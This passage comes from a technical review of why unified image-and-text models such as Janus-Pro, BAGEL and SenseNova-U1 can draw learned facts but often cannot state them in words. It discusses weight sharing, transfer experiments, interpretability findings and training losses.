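| Split by data type | Together | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
| Split by task | Together | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

With shared weights, joint training slightly improved understanding but made image generation worse. Wu and colleagues describe the decline in generation as substantial on all their measures, but the GenEval2 score, which reflects whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, hardly changed. Most of the decline was in image quality. When they split the network by data type, joint training improved image generation but made understanding worse.

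Splitting by task avoided both problems, but some of the gain may come from additional training. Wu and colleagues also had that version reconstruct partly hidden images, an exercise that made up 20% of its training mixture. Like the other standard benchmarks, these tests don't measure verbal recall.

### What passes between drawing and describing

If separate weights prevent knowledge from passing between images and text, training on one task should do little to improve performance on the other. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests this by combining a fixed 50 billion tokens of one kind of training data with up to 200 billion of another.

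Training on more text improved both image understanding and image generation. More training on image understanding improved image generation but slightly lowered language scores. The researchers attribute this drop mostly to the difference between captions and ordinary prose. More training on image generation had only small, mixed effects on language and image understanding. All these patterns also appeared with the three other methods of encoding images.

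Drawing practice may have had a weak effect because it mostly changed weights that text doesn't use. But the split between text and image weights can't be the whole explanation. When the model captions a picture, it uses the image feed-forward layers that drawing practice also trained, yet understanding didn't benefit. The benchmarks also tested general ability, so a model might have learned to state a few facts from the images without a visible change in its scores.

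The researchers then searched for the best mixture. With text fixed at 70%, they cut drawing data from 15% to 5% and gave the difference to image understanding. The average understanding score rose from 38.1 to 38.5, and the drawing score on GenEval, an earlier version of GenEval2, rose from 0.219 to 0.237. They used the same random seed throughout, and scores often rise and fall by similar amounts between neighbouring mixtures, so the exact optimum is uncertain, but drawing clearly didn't collapse when its share of the data fell by two thirds.

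The timing of image training also matters. In another set of runs, the researchers trained models on up to 800 billion tokens of text, then gave each the same further training on text and images. The image feed-forward layers always started from random weights. The longer the text-only phase, the smaller these layers' outputs became and the less attention the models gave to image tokens. The researchers call this "vision laziness". Models built on a finished language model, such as BAGEL and Janus-Pro, also start image training late. Their image-specific computation may therefore contribute less than if they had been trained on both from the start, although the size of a layer's output is a poor measure of how many facts it stores.

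### Removing yellow from half the training data

To test whether a particular piece of knowledge transfers from one task to the other, which general benchmarks can't show, the researchers used CLEVR, a program that renders simple 3D scenes. They made about a million scenes, each with one to seven objects, and used every scene for three kinds of training: drawing from a caption, captioning, and answering questions about the picture.

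To test the transfer of "yellow", the researchers removed every scene with a yellow object from the drawing data but left yellow in the captions and questions used for understanding. They then did the reverse. As upper and lower bounds, they trained one model with yellow in both kinds of data and another with yellow in neither. They repeated this for other colours, and for shapes, sizes, numbers of objects and spatial relations such as "front-left".

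Knowledge of colours and shapes didn't transfer between understanding and drawing in either direction. A model that had seen yellow only in understanding tasks drew yellow objects no better than one that had never encountered the colour. A model that had learned to draw yellow objects couldn't name the colour when shown one, although later retraining showed that the drawing practice had some lasting benefit.

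Relations, sizes and counts transferred at least partly from understanding to drawing. In the other direction, only counts transferred, and the effect was small. The researchers used 100 questions or prompts for each removed concept, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A small effect on one concept could easily be noise.

The failure to name yellow looks very much like modal aphasia, but the test is easier than verbal recall because the picture is in the input. The model also had to write the exact word that the researchers had removed from its understanding data, so it had seen "yellow" only in drawing prompts and had no practice giving it as an answer about an image. The training-signal explanation fits this failure at least as well as separate weights do.

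Separate weights don't explain the difference between concepts either. All these models had the same split feed-forward layers, but "large" could transfer from understanding to drawing while "yellow" couldn't. The split also doesn't explain why transfer mostly went one way, because captioning and drawing both use the image weights for pictures and the text weights for text. The researchers would have had to repeat the experiment with fully shared weights to find out how much the split matters.

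The experiment with colours and shapes shows that the network didn't connect the two uses of "yellow". The researchers interpret this failure as support for designs that separate drawing from understanding, but it is no evidence that more separation would help.

### Drawing practice that does reach text

Wu and colleagues found clearer benefits when drawing and understanding depended on closely related skills. In one experiment, they used SVG, a format that describes a picture as a short program of lines, curves and shapes, and trained their task-split model both to write the code for a given image and to draw the image for given code. Learning both tasks raised the model's score for writing code from 80.64 to 81.70 and for drawing from 80.21 to 86.52.

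They also asked the model questions about what a piece of SVG code would look like when rendered, without showing it the picture. To answer, the model had to work out the combined effect of several instructions, so it couldn't just copy a colour from the code. Joint training improved accuracy on this test and also made the rough shape of the picture appear earlier in the drawing process.

In this example, visual training improved written answers with no image in the input, even though the images being generated had their own weights. One likely reason is that the code is text, so it goes through the language branch during drawing. Errors in the drawing can therefore change the weights that later process the same code for a written answer. The experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism, since the model was also trained to turn images into code. It doesn't test memory either, because the code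 contains everything needed to work out the answer.

Results on geometry were similar. Wu and colleagues added practice at drawing and editing diagrams to a model's training on geometry problems, and its score on the Geometry3K benchmark rose from 59.90 to 65.39. When they turned the same additional examples into written descriptions, the score was 63.56. On another benchmark, PGPS9K, the written descriptions worked slightly better than the drawings, with 73.90 against 73.40. Separate weights for generation evidently don't prevent drawing practice from improving text output, but the improvement depends on the task.

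### The gap in a shared backbone

The experiments on Janus-Pro provide the strongest argument against separate weights as a general explanation. The model has separate encoders, adaptors and output heads, but they are connected by what Chen and colleagues call a "unified autoregressive transformer", which processes text tokens and image codes with the same attention weights and feed-forward layers.

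The separate parts could still have caused the gap if they had learned the portraits themselves. This is a real possibility, because some of what it takes to turn a name into a picture can evidently be learned outside the language model. In the first stage of Janus-Pro's training, Chen and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the adaptors and the image head, using the names of image categories as prompts. The model still learned to draw reasonable pictures of the categories.

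Aerni and colleagues ruled this out for their portraits by updating only the backbone. The link between Halsey Welson's name and her appearance therefore had to be in weights that Janus-Pro also uses for text, yet the model's accuracy on questions about her was still close to chance. So a model can have a large recall gap without separate backbone weights for images and text.

The last step towards a word still uses different weights from the last step towards a picture, because the output heads are separate. Shared weights can also behave differently in the two tasks. For example, a feed-forward unit that adds information about blue hair is available at the end of a written question, but it has no effect if the hidden state there doesn't match its $u_r$.

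Knowledge Transfer Probing tests three models, including BAGEL, which has separate branches. Li and colleagues found a smaller average gap in BAGEL than in the other two, the opposite of what we'd expect if splitting the weights made the gap worse. But BAGEL also drew the fewest facts correctly, 31% on average, which limited how large its gap could be. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the weights.

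| | BAGEL | SenseNova-U1 | GLM-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image format | One encoder for reading, another for drawing | Pixels | Discrete codes |
| Image loss | Squared error | Squared error | Token prediction |
| Weight of text loss relative to image loss | 0.005 | 0.01 | Same objective for both |
| Training steps | 4,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Batch size | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The three models also had different pretraining, and Li and colleagues mention separate branches only in their description of BAGEL. Any of these differences could affect how well a model draws a jersey number or states it in words. Li and colleagues leave the effect of architecture to future work. To isolate that effect, someone would need to train two versions of one model, one with shared weights and one with split weights, on the same invented facts and compare their recall gaps at similar drawing accuracy.

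## Separate representations inside shared weights

In Janus-Pro and Harmon, the recall gap arose inside a shared backbone. SenseNova-U1 is less useful evidence here because *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) lists it, along with BAGEL, as using separate transformer blocks.

A shared backbone can still separate the knowledge used for drawing from the knowledge used for describing in two ways. It can encode a detail along a hidden-state direction that doesn't affect the text head's output, or it can retrieve the detail only when the model is prompted for an image.

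### A two-direction example

In the abstract images of Aerni and colleagues, "pectatinul" means red. Suppose that a single feed-forward unit in a shared backbone stores this fact, and that the hidden state has only two numbers. The unit adds $s\,d$ to the hidden state, where $d = (1, 0)$ and

$$s = \max(0,\; n + r - 4).$$

Here $n$ is 4 if attention has brought in the word "pectatinul" and 0 if it hasn't. The value of $r$ is 4 when the prompt asks for an image and initially 0 when it asks a question. The unit is therefore active only when the word and the request for an image occur together. The prompt controls whether the model uses the stored fact, which is called gating.

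To keep the image side simple, let the image head have one code for each of the six colours, and let its weights for red be $(1, 0)$, the direction in which the unit writes. The text head's weights for the word "red" are $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, at an angle $\theta$ to that direction. All other colours score zero in both heads. The probability that the model says "red" is then

$$p = \frac{e^{s\cos\theta}}{e^{s\cos\theta} + 5}.$$

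For a drawing, $s$ is 4 and the angle is zero, so the model picks red 92% of the time. For a question, $s$ is 0 and the model picks "red" one time in six, which is chance. If the two directions are orthogonal, the model still guesses even when the question fully activates the unit. The table shows how the probability of "red" rises as the angle shrinks and the question activates the unit more strongly.

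| Angle between the directions | $s = 0$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 2$ | $s = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 75° | 17% | 21% | 25% | 36% |
| 60° | 17% | 25% | 35% | 60% |
| 30° | 17% | 32% | 53% | 86% |
| 0° | 17% | 35% | 60% | 92% |

Fixing only one of the two problems doesn't help, and every entry in the first row and first column stays at 17%. But the directions don't have to match closely. At 75°, raising $s$ to 16 would bring the answer to 93%.

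These are probabilities for a model that samples its answer. A model that always outputs the highest-scoring word would change its answers more abruptly. Suppose a bias toward "blue" adds 1.5 to that word's score. At 60° and $s = 2$, "red" scores 1 and the model always outputs "blue". At $s = 4$, "red" scores 2 and the model is always right. A model can therefore score near chance even when its representation is almost strong enough to produce the right answer.

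A linear probe could tell the two failures apart. If the directions are orthogonal and the question activates the unit, the hidden state is $(4, 0)$, and the probe could detect red. If the question doesn't activate the unit, the hidden state is $(0, 0)$, which contains no information about red.

We'd also expect near-orthogonal directions by default in a large hidden state. The cosine between two random directions in Janus-Pro's 4,096 dimensions typically differs from zero by only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, so the angle between them is within about a degree of 90°. Janus-Pro's randomly initialised image head therefore probably began with directions for red that were almost orthogonal to the text head's direction for "red". Later training could have brought these directions together, or added a unit that detects $(1, 0)$ and writes $(0, 1)$, which would translate the drawing's red into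 the word. A shared backbone has room for such a unit, but would learn one only if training encouraged it.

Gating can start at the name itself only if the instruction comes first, as in "draw a pectatinul". Otherwise it has to start at a later position.

### Concepts that respond to images or to text

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) examined how far four models separate pictures from text. The models, CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, represent both in a common space. The researchers passed COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, through each model and collected 600,000 embeddings, the vectors that represent whole pictures or captions. They then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. They call these directions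 concepts.

For each concept $i$, they compared its average activation $z_i$ on images and on text:

$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}.$$

A concept that responds only to images scores 1, and one that responds only to text scores 0. In all four models, concepts scoring near 0 or 1 accounted for nearly all the activation.

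The directions themselves are less separate than that suggests. Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested how well each concept's direction, used alone, could distinguish pictures from text. Many did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. A concept can therefore respond almost only to pictures even if its direction barely distinguishes pictures from text.

A threshold in the autoencoder explains this. If pictures of surfboards score 1.0 along some direction, captions about surfboards score 0.8, and the threshold is 0.9, the concept activates only for the pictures, although it is nearly as strong in the captions. Feed-forward units have a similar threshold, so a small difference between two prompts could switch a memory on or off in the same way. But this is only an analogy, because the threshold that Papadimitriou and colleagues studied isn't part of the models.

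They also looked for links between image concepts and text concepts. Their bridge score for concepts $i$ and $j$ is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\right] \times (d_i \cdot d_j),$$

where the average runs over matching pictures and captions. The first factor is high when the two concepts respond to matching pairs. The second is the cosine of the angle between their directions, the same quantity as $\cos\theta$ in the example above. An image concept for surfboards, for instance, had strong links to a whole cluster of related descriptions. Aerni and colleagues suggest that limited transfer of this kind may be the basis of modal aphasia.

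The study makes it plausible that one space can hold an image version and a text version of the same concept, at an angle to each other that is neither 0° nor 90°. It provides little evidence about shared weights, because CLIP and the SigLIP models encode images and text with separate networks. It also covers only pictures and captions given to the models as input, while visual recall starts from a name alone.

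The method would probably work poorly for a fact as rare as Halsey Welson's hair colour. In SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 concepts accounted for about 99% of the activation. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder with five random seeds, the similarity between runs was 0.92 for these common concepts (1 is a perfect match), but only 0.16 on average over all concepts. Rare concepts such as "yaks" were often coherent, but might not appear again in a new autoencoder.

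### Different components, similar functions

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) examines the internals of Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, which process images and text in one backbone but produce only text. Each of the five tasks had an image version and a text version with the same content. In the counting task, for example, a model answered "How many bananas are there?" about either a picture of objects or a list of words. The other tasks were arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, the sentiment of a scene, and facts about people and landmarks.

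For each version, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance. A component was an attention head or a single feed-forward unit at a particular position in the prompt. They estimated how much each component affected the answer, then kept the smallest set of top-scoring components that preserved over 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the activations of all other components with those from a different prompt. The text circuits contained 7% of the components on average, and the picture circuits 15%.

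They then compared the two circuits and swapped parts between them to see whether components found with pictures would work for text, and vice versa.

| Part of the prompt | Overlap, corrected for chance | Effect of exchanging the components |
|---|---|---|
| The picture or the text about it | About 0% | Performance fell to the random baseline |
| The question | 12% | Little |
| The last position, where the answer begins | 38% | Little |

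The 12% figure is the most surprising because the question is the same in both versions. A backbone with shared weights can evidently process identical words with mostly different components, depending on what came before them. This makes it more plausible that Janus-Pro uses different components for "Halsey Welson" when it draws her and when it answers a question about her.

The exchange experiment limits what we can conclude from low overlap, though. Components that can replace each other must accept and produce compatible hidden states. In the two-direction example, such components would be different units that write in similar directions, which wouldn't cause a recall gap. The low overlap could also partly reflect redundancy. If several components can do the same job, the search may pick different ones for each version.

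The difference lay in how the models processed the picture itself. Nikankin and colleagues found that the hidden states of image tokens gradually became more similar to those of the matching text, but much of this happened in late layers, after other positions had already copied information from the image tokens. To test whether the delay mattered, they ran each picture through the model twice and inserted later-layer hidden states from the first run into earlier layers on the second. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between the picture and text versions. Doing the same with text prompts gave smaller gains in roughly 79% of cases, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

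On factual recall, the three models gained only 0.3, 2.4 and 1.8 points. This task is the closest to recalling a fact about Halsey Welson, although the model sees the person or landmark and answers in words. The recall gap reverses this arrangement, with the same name as input and different kinds of output. A similar delay is still possible, and the answer may be wrong if later positions copy from the name before the model has converted a visual detail into a form that text can use.

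### The case for a shared space

Other researchers emphasise how much different kinds of input share inside a model. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that a language model places inputs with similar meanings near one another in its middle layers, even if they come from different languages or kinds of data. The name comes from a theory of the brain in which a central hub connects specialised regions. The paper reports this pattern in LLaVA, which takes in images, and SALMONN, which takes in audio. It also reports that adding a direction derived from English words could change how a model processed other kinds of input.

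If a unified model also had such a hub for its outputs, it would represent red in roughly the same direction whether it was about to draw it or say it. The recall gap would then need another explanation, such as gating. But LLaVA and SALMONN answer in text, so the experiments show that models can represent pictures and sounds in a space organised around words. They leave open whether that space would also include a detail learned for drawing.

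*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) points out a further limit of the steering test. Adding a direction can show that it influences the output, but not that the model normally relies on it. In three models that take in audio, this later study therefore also switches off individual neurons that respond to the same concept in audio and text. Similarly, a model might say "red" when a researcher adds the drawing's direction for red, even if it never uses that direction in an ordinary answer.

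Even networks trained separately have similarities. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision models and language models represent matching pictures and captions in similar ways, most of all in their middle to late layers. The similarity fell sharply when the researchers altered the meaning, but hardly changed when they altered only superficial appearance. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes the similarity between language and vision models more precisely, as approximate agreement up to a rotation.

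A rotation preserves every relation between concepts but can still make them unreadable. Suppose that red is $(1, 0)$ and blue is $(0, 1)$ in the space used for drawing, and that the space used for text is rotated by 90°, so that red is $(0, 1)$ and blue is $(-1, 0)$. The distance between red and blue is the same in both spaces. But if the drawing space's vector for blue reaches the text head unchanged, "red" scores 1 and "blue" scores 0, so the model answers "red" with some confidence. So even when two networks have similar geometry, there can still be a large recall gap inside one of them, unless that network has learned to undo the rotation between its own two spaces.

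Two studies deal with unified models directly. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) removed a direction associated with vision and language from the hidden states of models doing text-only tasks. The direction had a causal effect in nine of ten configurations, and removing it harmed spatial imagery tasks more than symbol manipulation tasks. In BAGEL and Janus-Pro, this selective harm appeared mainly in layers of the generation path. On the understanding path, the direction overlapped with the largest components of the hidden state, so removing it did broad damage. This is evidence that visual representations are not completely separate from reasoning in text. However, it concerns imagining a layout that the prompt describes, which is a different task from recalling a colour that the prompt leaves out.

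*What Generation Knows* (2026) compares the visual representations that six unified models, again including BAGEL and Janus-Pro, use for generation and for understanding. It uses 2,084 pairs of pictures that differ in one small respect, such as an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. The paper describes an advantage for the generation representations and proposes further training to make the information in them usable for understanding. This fits the idea that a model can contain visual detail that doesn't reach its answers. However, the models receive the pictures as input, and BAGEL and Janus-Pro encode pictures differently for the two purposes, so some of the difference may come from separate weights.

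### The part that a model can put into words

A language model may also have representations that it uses but can't report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that takes in images but produces text. They looked for directions in the hidden state that make a model more likely to say a given word, immediately or later.

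To do this, they measured how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ affects the final hidden state at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$. If $w_k$ is the text head's row of weights for word $k$, then

$$v_k = J_\ell^{\top} w_k$$

is the direction at layer $\ell$ that, on average, most increases the score of that word. The verbalizable part of a hidden state is the part that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce.

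Gurnee and colleagues then split the model's representation of a concept into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance. A vector with 6.5% of its squared length in that part points about 75° away from it.

Researchers prompted the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the representation of its choice with that of another item. When they swapped only the verbalizable parts of the representations, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped only the remainders, scaled to the same size, this happened in 5% of trials. That rate fell to zero when they also kept the new concept from entering the verbalizable part at later layers. So most of a representation can have almost no influence on the model's answer.

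Another experiment produced a mismatch much like modal aphasia, though entirely within text. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the verbalizable direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said French when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. Evidently, the model also had information about the language in a form that guided its writing and didn't depend on the direction it used for its report. The researchers found the same pattern across eight passages.

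A test with line lengths gave a similar result, except that the model answered correctly. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the verbalizable part. Numbers did appear there when the model was asked for the width. Changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties changed the stated width but not the line breaks.

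This is good evidence that a network can use information that isn't in a reportable form. But the question also made the line width reportable, which doesn't seem to happen to the visual details when Janus-Pro answers questions about the portraits. To explain the recall gap this way, we'd need a reason why the model can convert a line width into words but not a hair colour. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism that moves information into the verbalizable part. Their method also finds only concepts that a single token can name, so it might miss a visual detail that the model could describe in several words.

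It is a conjecture that visual details lie outside the verbalizable part, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't test it on image generation. They predict that models that generate images could develop a visual component in their workspace, the set of representations that many parts of the network can use. This is a different claim, and it might even count against the conjecture, because visual details would be easier to report if the parts that produce text could also use the visual component.

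The closest experiment on unified models is V-LENS, the method in *The Elephant in the Question*, which turns a hidden state from a question, a story or the model's own reply into an image. Suppose a model answers "green" when asked what colour "pectatinul" means, but V-LENS turns a hidden state from the same question into a red picture. The hidden state might have contained red in a direction that only the image output could use, or it might have contained only the word "pectatinul", and the model retrieved the colour while drawing the picture.

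## Training that teaches drawing but not describing

Regardless of how a network stores the portraits, Janus-Pro's training on them never rewarded it for writing "blue" after the name Halsey Welson. We can see this by writing out the training loss.

### Two losses and a missing term

Let $n$ be the name and $z_1, \dots, z_{576}$ the codes of the portrait. When a model like Janus-Pro practises drawing, its loss is

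$$L_{\text{draw}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{576} \log P(z_i \mid n, z_{<i}),$$

where $z_{<i}$ stands for the codes before $z_i$. When it practises captioning, the picture $v$ comes first and the loss covers the caption's words $y_1, \dots, y_T$:

$$L_{\text{caption}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid v, y_{<t}).$$

Verbal recall depends on $P(\text{blue} \mid n, q)$, where $q$ is the question about hair colour and no picture is given. Neither loss includes this probability, because the drawing loss contains only probabilities of image codes and every term in the captioning loss is conditioned on the picture.

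Putting the name in a portrait's caption doesn't teach the model to state the hair colour from the name alone. If the caption is "Halsey Welson has blue hair", the loss includes the probability of "blue" given the portrait and the words "Halsey Welson has". The model can make that probability high by reading the colour off the portrait, so it doesn't need to remember anything about the name. A more detailed drawing prompt doesn't help either, because the drawing loss has no terms for the words of the prompt. Training on the prompt "Halsey Welson, who has blue hair" would give the model practice at turning the word "blue" into blue hair, but none at predicting the word. Only text that has no picture and gives the name before the colour trains the model to predict the colour from the name alone.

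Training on drawing can still change the written answer, because both tasks use the backbone's weights. But this training adjusts those weights only to make the image codes more accurate.

In principle, a model could work out the answer from the two things it did practise. If the name adds nothing once the picture is visible, the rules of probability give

$$P(\text{blue} \mid n) = \sum_v P(v \mid n)\, P(\text{blue} \mid v).$$

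Drawing trains the first factor and captioning trains the second. Suppose a model gives Halsey Welson blue hair in 90% of its portraits, and correctly names the colour in 95% of those. The sum is then at least 0.855. But the model doesn't compute this sum when someone asks about her hair. Its answer comes from a separate run with no picture, and no loss penalises it for giving "blue" a probability of one in six there. (A visual chain of thought roughly approximates the sum by drawing one picture and reading it.)

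### What one portrait teaches

Specifying one of the 600 combinations of attributes takes $\log_2 600 \approx 9.2$ bits, which four short answers can convey. Janus-Pro makes 576 predictions to draw a portrait. It trained on each portrait about a hundred times, so it made roughly 58,000 predictions of image codes conditioned on each name, but it never had to predict those answers. Aerni and colleagues mixed no other data into Janus-Pro's training on faces, so the model had no practice at writing text during this stage.

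These totals exaggerate how much drawing teaches about a name, though. Once the model has the first few codes for blue hair, it can predict many of the others from them without using the name. There are 600 equally common names, so on average a name can carry at most $\log_2 600 \approx 9.2$ bits of information about its portrait, the same as for the written description. Spread over 576 codes, that is 0.016 bits per code, whereas choosing one code from a vocabulary of 16,384 can take up to 14 bits.

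At most positions, the drawing loss only weakly rewards using the name, but Janus-Pro still learned most of the attributes. A fairly small amount of text might have been enough to teach it the words too.

### Why captions leave out what anyone can see

People usually write captions for readers who can see the picture, so a caption is most useful when it adds what the picture can't show, such as a name or a place. Li and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a local building. The photograph may show the building's structure and ornamentation, while the caption gives only its name or location.

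Training pictures can come with even less description. Wu and colleagues included about 1.2 million pictures with only a category name as the prompt in the training data for the original Janus. They also cut captions to the first sentence a quarter of the time so that the model would draw well from short prompts. Chen and colleagues moved the category names to an early stage of Janus-Pro's training and used more detailed descriptions after that.

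Longer captions solve only part of the problem. Wu and colleagues had a multimodal model write new captions for some of their pictures, and these captions may well mention blue hair. But a captioning model can only name people it recognises, so it would probably describe an obscure person as "a woman with blue hair". The resulting data would pair her name with her picture in some examples and her picture with a description in others, but her name and the description would rarely appear together in text.

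Even a very long caption can omit the detail a model is later asked about. In the data of Li and colleagues, a caption for Lomarra's badge mentions its wine-red enamel, its gold border, the tablecloth under it and a potted succulent beside it. They deliberately left out that the badge is a triangle. BAGEL learned to draw the triangle but named the wrong shape when asked.

### Similar failures in language models

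A language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" may fail to learn that B is A. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. Aerni and colleagues say that modal aphasia is a different failure with a similar cause, because in both cases the training data contains one form of an association much more often than the other.

The reversal curse is a good comparison for the loss but not for the task. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B given A, and the loss has no term for A given B. Similarly, the loss for drawing Halsey Welson from her name has no term for describing her in words. But the reverse of drawing her is naming her from her portrait, while describing her still starts from her name and changes only the form of the output. A model could therefore overcome the reversal curse completely and still be unable to state her hair colour.

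Allen-Zhu and Li studied whether a language model can recall a fact when the question differs from the training text. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites them for the finding that models generalise better after training on several paraphrases of a fact. This fits the portrait results quite well, since Aerni and colleagues showed the models only one picture of each person. It fits the jersey results less well, because Li and colleagues showed each jersey in about 25 settings, the visual equivalent of paraphrasing, and none of the three models could state more than 2% of the numbers. Unlike paraphrases, which vary the words that lead to a fact, these pictures varied the scene, and the text always left out the number.

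### Learning a face and recognising its description

Wen and colleagues tested how well Google's Gemma-3, which outputs only text, can apply what it learns from pictures to descriptions, and vice versa. They invented 100 people and made 100 training pictures and 100 training descriptions of each. One version of the model learned to name people from their pictures, and another from their descriptions. They then tested both versions on new pictures and new descriptions of the same people.

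The figures below come from versions that also learned a favourite number for each person, three versions per row.

| Trained to name people from | Correct from descriptions | Correct from pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100% | 35–36% |
| Pictures | 62–68% | 100% |

The gap is about 65 percentage points after training on descriptions and 32 to 38 after training on pictures. Each score is based on one test item per person, so a score near 35% has a standard error of about 5 points.

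Guessing among 100 names would score about 1%, so a lot of knowledge transferred, far more than Janus-Pro showed with its portraits. One likely reason is that both of Wen and colleagues' tasks end in the same written name. The model only has to treat a picture and a description as similar inputs, and its earlier training had already taught it to relate pictures to words. Janus-Pro had to produce a kind of output it had never been trained to produce for these names.

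Several remedies didn't close the gap. Using a new picture or description in every pass through the data raised accuracy on both kinds of test, and so did using larger versions of the model, with 12 and 27 billion parameters. But for any given accuracy on the practised kind of input, accuracy on the other kind was about the same as without these changes. Telling the model to recall what it had learned "from another domain" made no significant difference.

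Adding captioned pictures did help, provided that they resembled the training data. When Wen and colleagues also trained the model to caption pictures of other invented people, transfer improved in both directions, though they show the improvement only as curves, without figures. Ordinary captioned photographs from COCO did not help similarly. The additional training uses the captioning loss described above and includes nothing about the people in the test. It may work by teaching the model which words go with the features that distinguish the invented people, such as hairstyles and clothes, which COCO captions are less likely to mention.

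The favourite numbers are a closer parallel to verbal recall. To get from Halsey Welson's name to "blue", a model could combine two associations it has learned, from name to portrait and from portrait to word. Wen and colleagues trained models on two similar associations, from a person's description or picture to their name and from the name to the number, then asked for the number directly from a new description or picture. After training on descriptions, the model gave the right number for only 11% of new descriptions, although it was almost perfect on each step alone. After training on pictures, it was right for 65% of new pictures. Training on both steps therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them, but sometimes it can. The two steps here are linked by a name, which is much simpler than a portrait.

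Wen and colleagues also tried to overwrite the names the models had learned by training them to give every person a new one. Models that had learned the original names from pictures and were then trained on the new names with descriptions stopped giving the old names for descriptions, but mostly kept giving them for pictures. This suggests that models use partly separate routes to get from pictures and from descriptions to a name, even when the name is the same. The missing training signal alone doesn't explain this separation.

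### Supplying written answers for half the facts

If the recall gap comes from a missing training signal, supplying that signal for some facts might also enable models to state others in words. Li and colleagues tested this by training models to draw all of their invented things but providing written answers for only half. They then asked the models about the other half, without including an image in the input or letting them draw before answering.

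Text-only alignment used ten questions and answers for each item in the first half, with brief reasoning before each answer. Interleaved alignment added examples in which the question ends with a request to think with images. The response in these examples contains some reasoning, a generated picture of the item, a reading of the relevant detail, and the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the half without written answers.

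| Fact | BAGEL, text-only | BAGEL, interleaved | GLM-Omni, text-only | GLM-Omni, interleaved | SenseNova-U1, text-only | SenseNova-U1, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Font colour | 4 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| Item count | 28 | 32 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Jersey number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Badge shape | 24 | 20 | 12 | 64 | 68 | 84 |
| Larger country | 52 | 56 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 96 |
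| Flag stripes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Book title | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 15.4 | 17.1 | 12.6 | 26.9 | 28.0 | 28.6 |

Before alignment, the averages were 8.9% for BAGEL, 14.6% for GLM-Omni and 20.0% for SenseNova-U1. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier scores appear to cover all 50 facts of each kind and the new ones only 25. GLM-Omni's earlier score of 2% on jersey numbers is one answer in 50, while every score in the table above is a multiple of 4%, or one answer in 25.

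BAGEL's improvement probably has little to do with knowledge, and it may only have learned to choose one of the valid options. Guessing would average 16.0%, and text-only alignment raised BAGEL's score from well below that level to just under it. On the larger-country task, its score rose from 24% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

SenseNova-U1, by contrast, named the larger country correctly for all 25 maps after interleaved alignment, which guessing would achieve about once in 33 million attempts. The wording of the questions probably didn't give the answer away, because we'd expect BAGEL and GLM-Omni to have used the same clue, and both stayed near or below chance. SenseNova-U1 also reached 84% on badge shapes. It had drawn 98% of both kinds of fact correctly before alignment, so its recall gap for shapes and countries had nearly closed. This is strong evidence that knowledge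 learned from drawing can become available in words when a model practises answering questions about similar things.

Jersey numbers and book titles didn't benefit. None of the models could state any number or title from the half without written answers. They could learn such facts from text, since they answered 72% of the number questions and 76–96% of the title questions in the half with written answers.

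One possible reason is how often the same answer comes up. There are only five badge shapes, so a model with written answers for 25 badges gets about five examples of each shape and can learn which one goes with the word "triangle". Written answers for 25 jerseys cover at most a quarter of the numbers from 0 to 99, and most book titles presumably occur only once. If so, alignment teaches the model to translate particular values into words instead of giving it general access to its visual memories. But some results don't fit this explanation. Fonts have only six colours, and GLM-Omni had drawn the right one 70% of the time, but it could state it only 24% of the time after interleaved alignment. It did learn to describe 40% of the flags, although guessing their stripes would score zero.

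Li and colleagues conclude that interleaved alignment works better than text-only alignment in all three models, but each model's average covers only 175 questions. The number of correct answers rose from 27 to 30 for BAGEL, from 49 to 50 for SenseNova-U1, and from 22 to 47 for GLM-Omni. Only GLM-Omni's gain is large enough to take seriously, and Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

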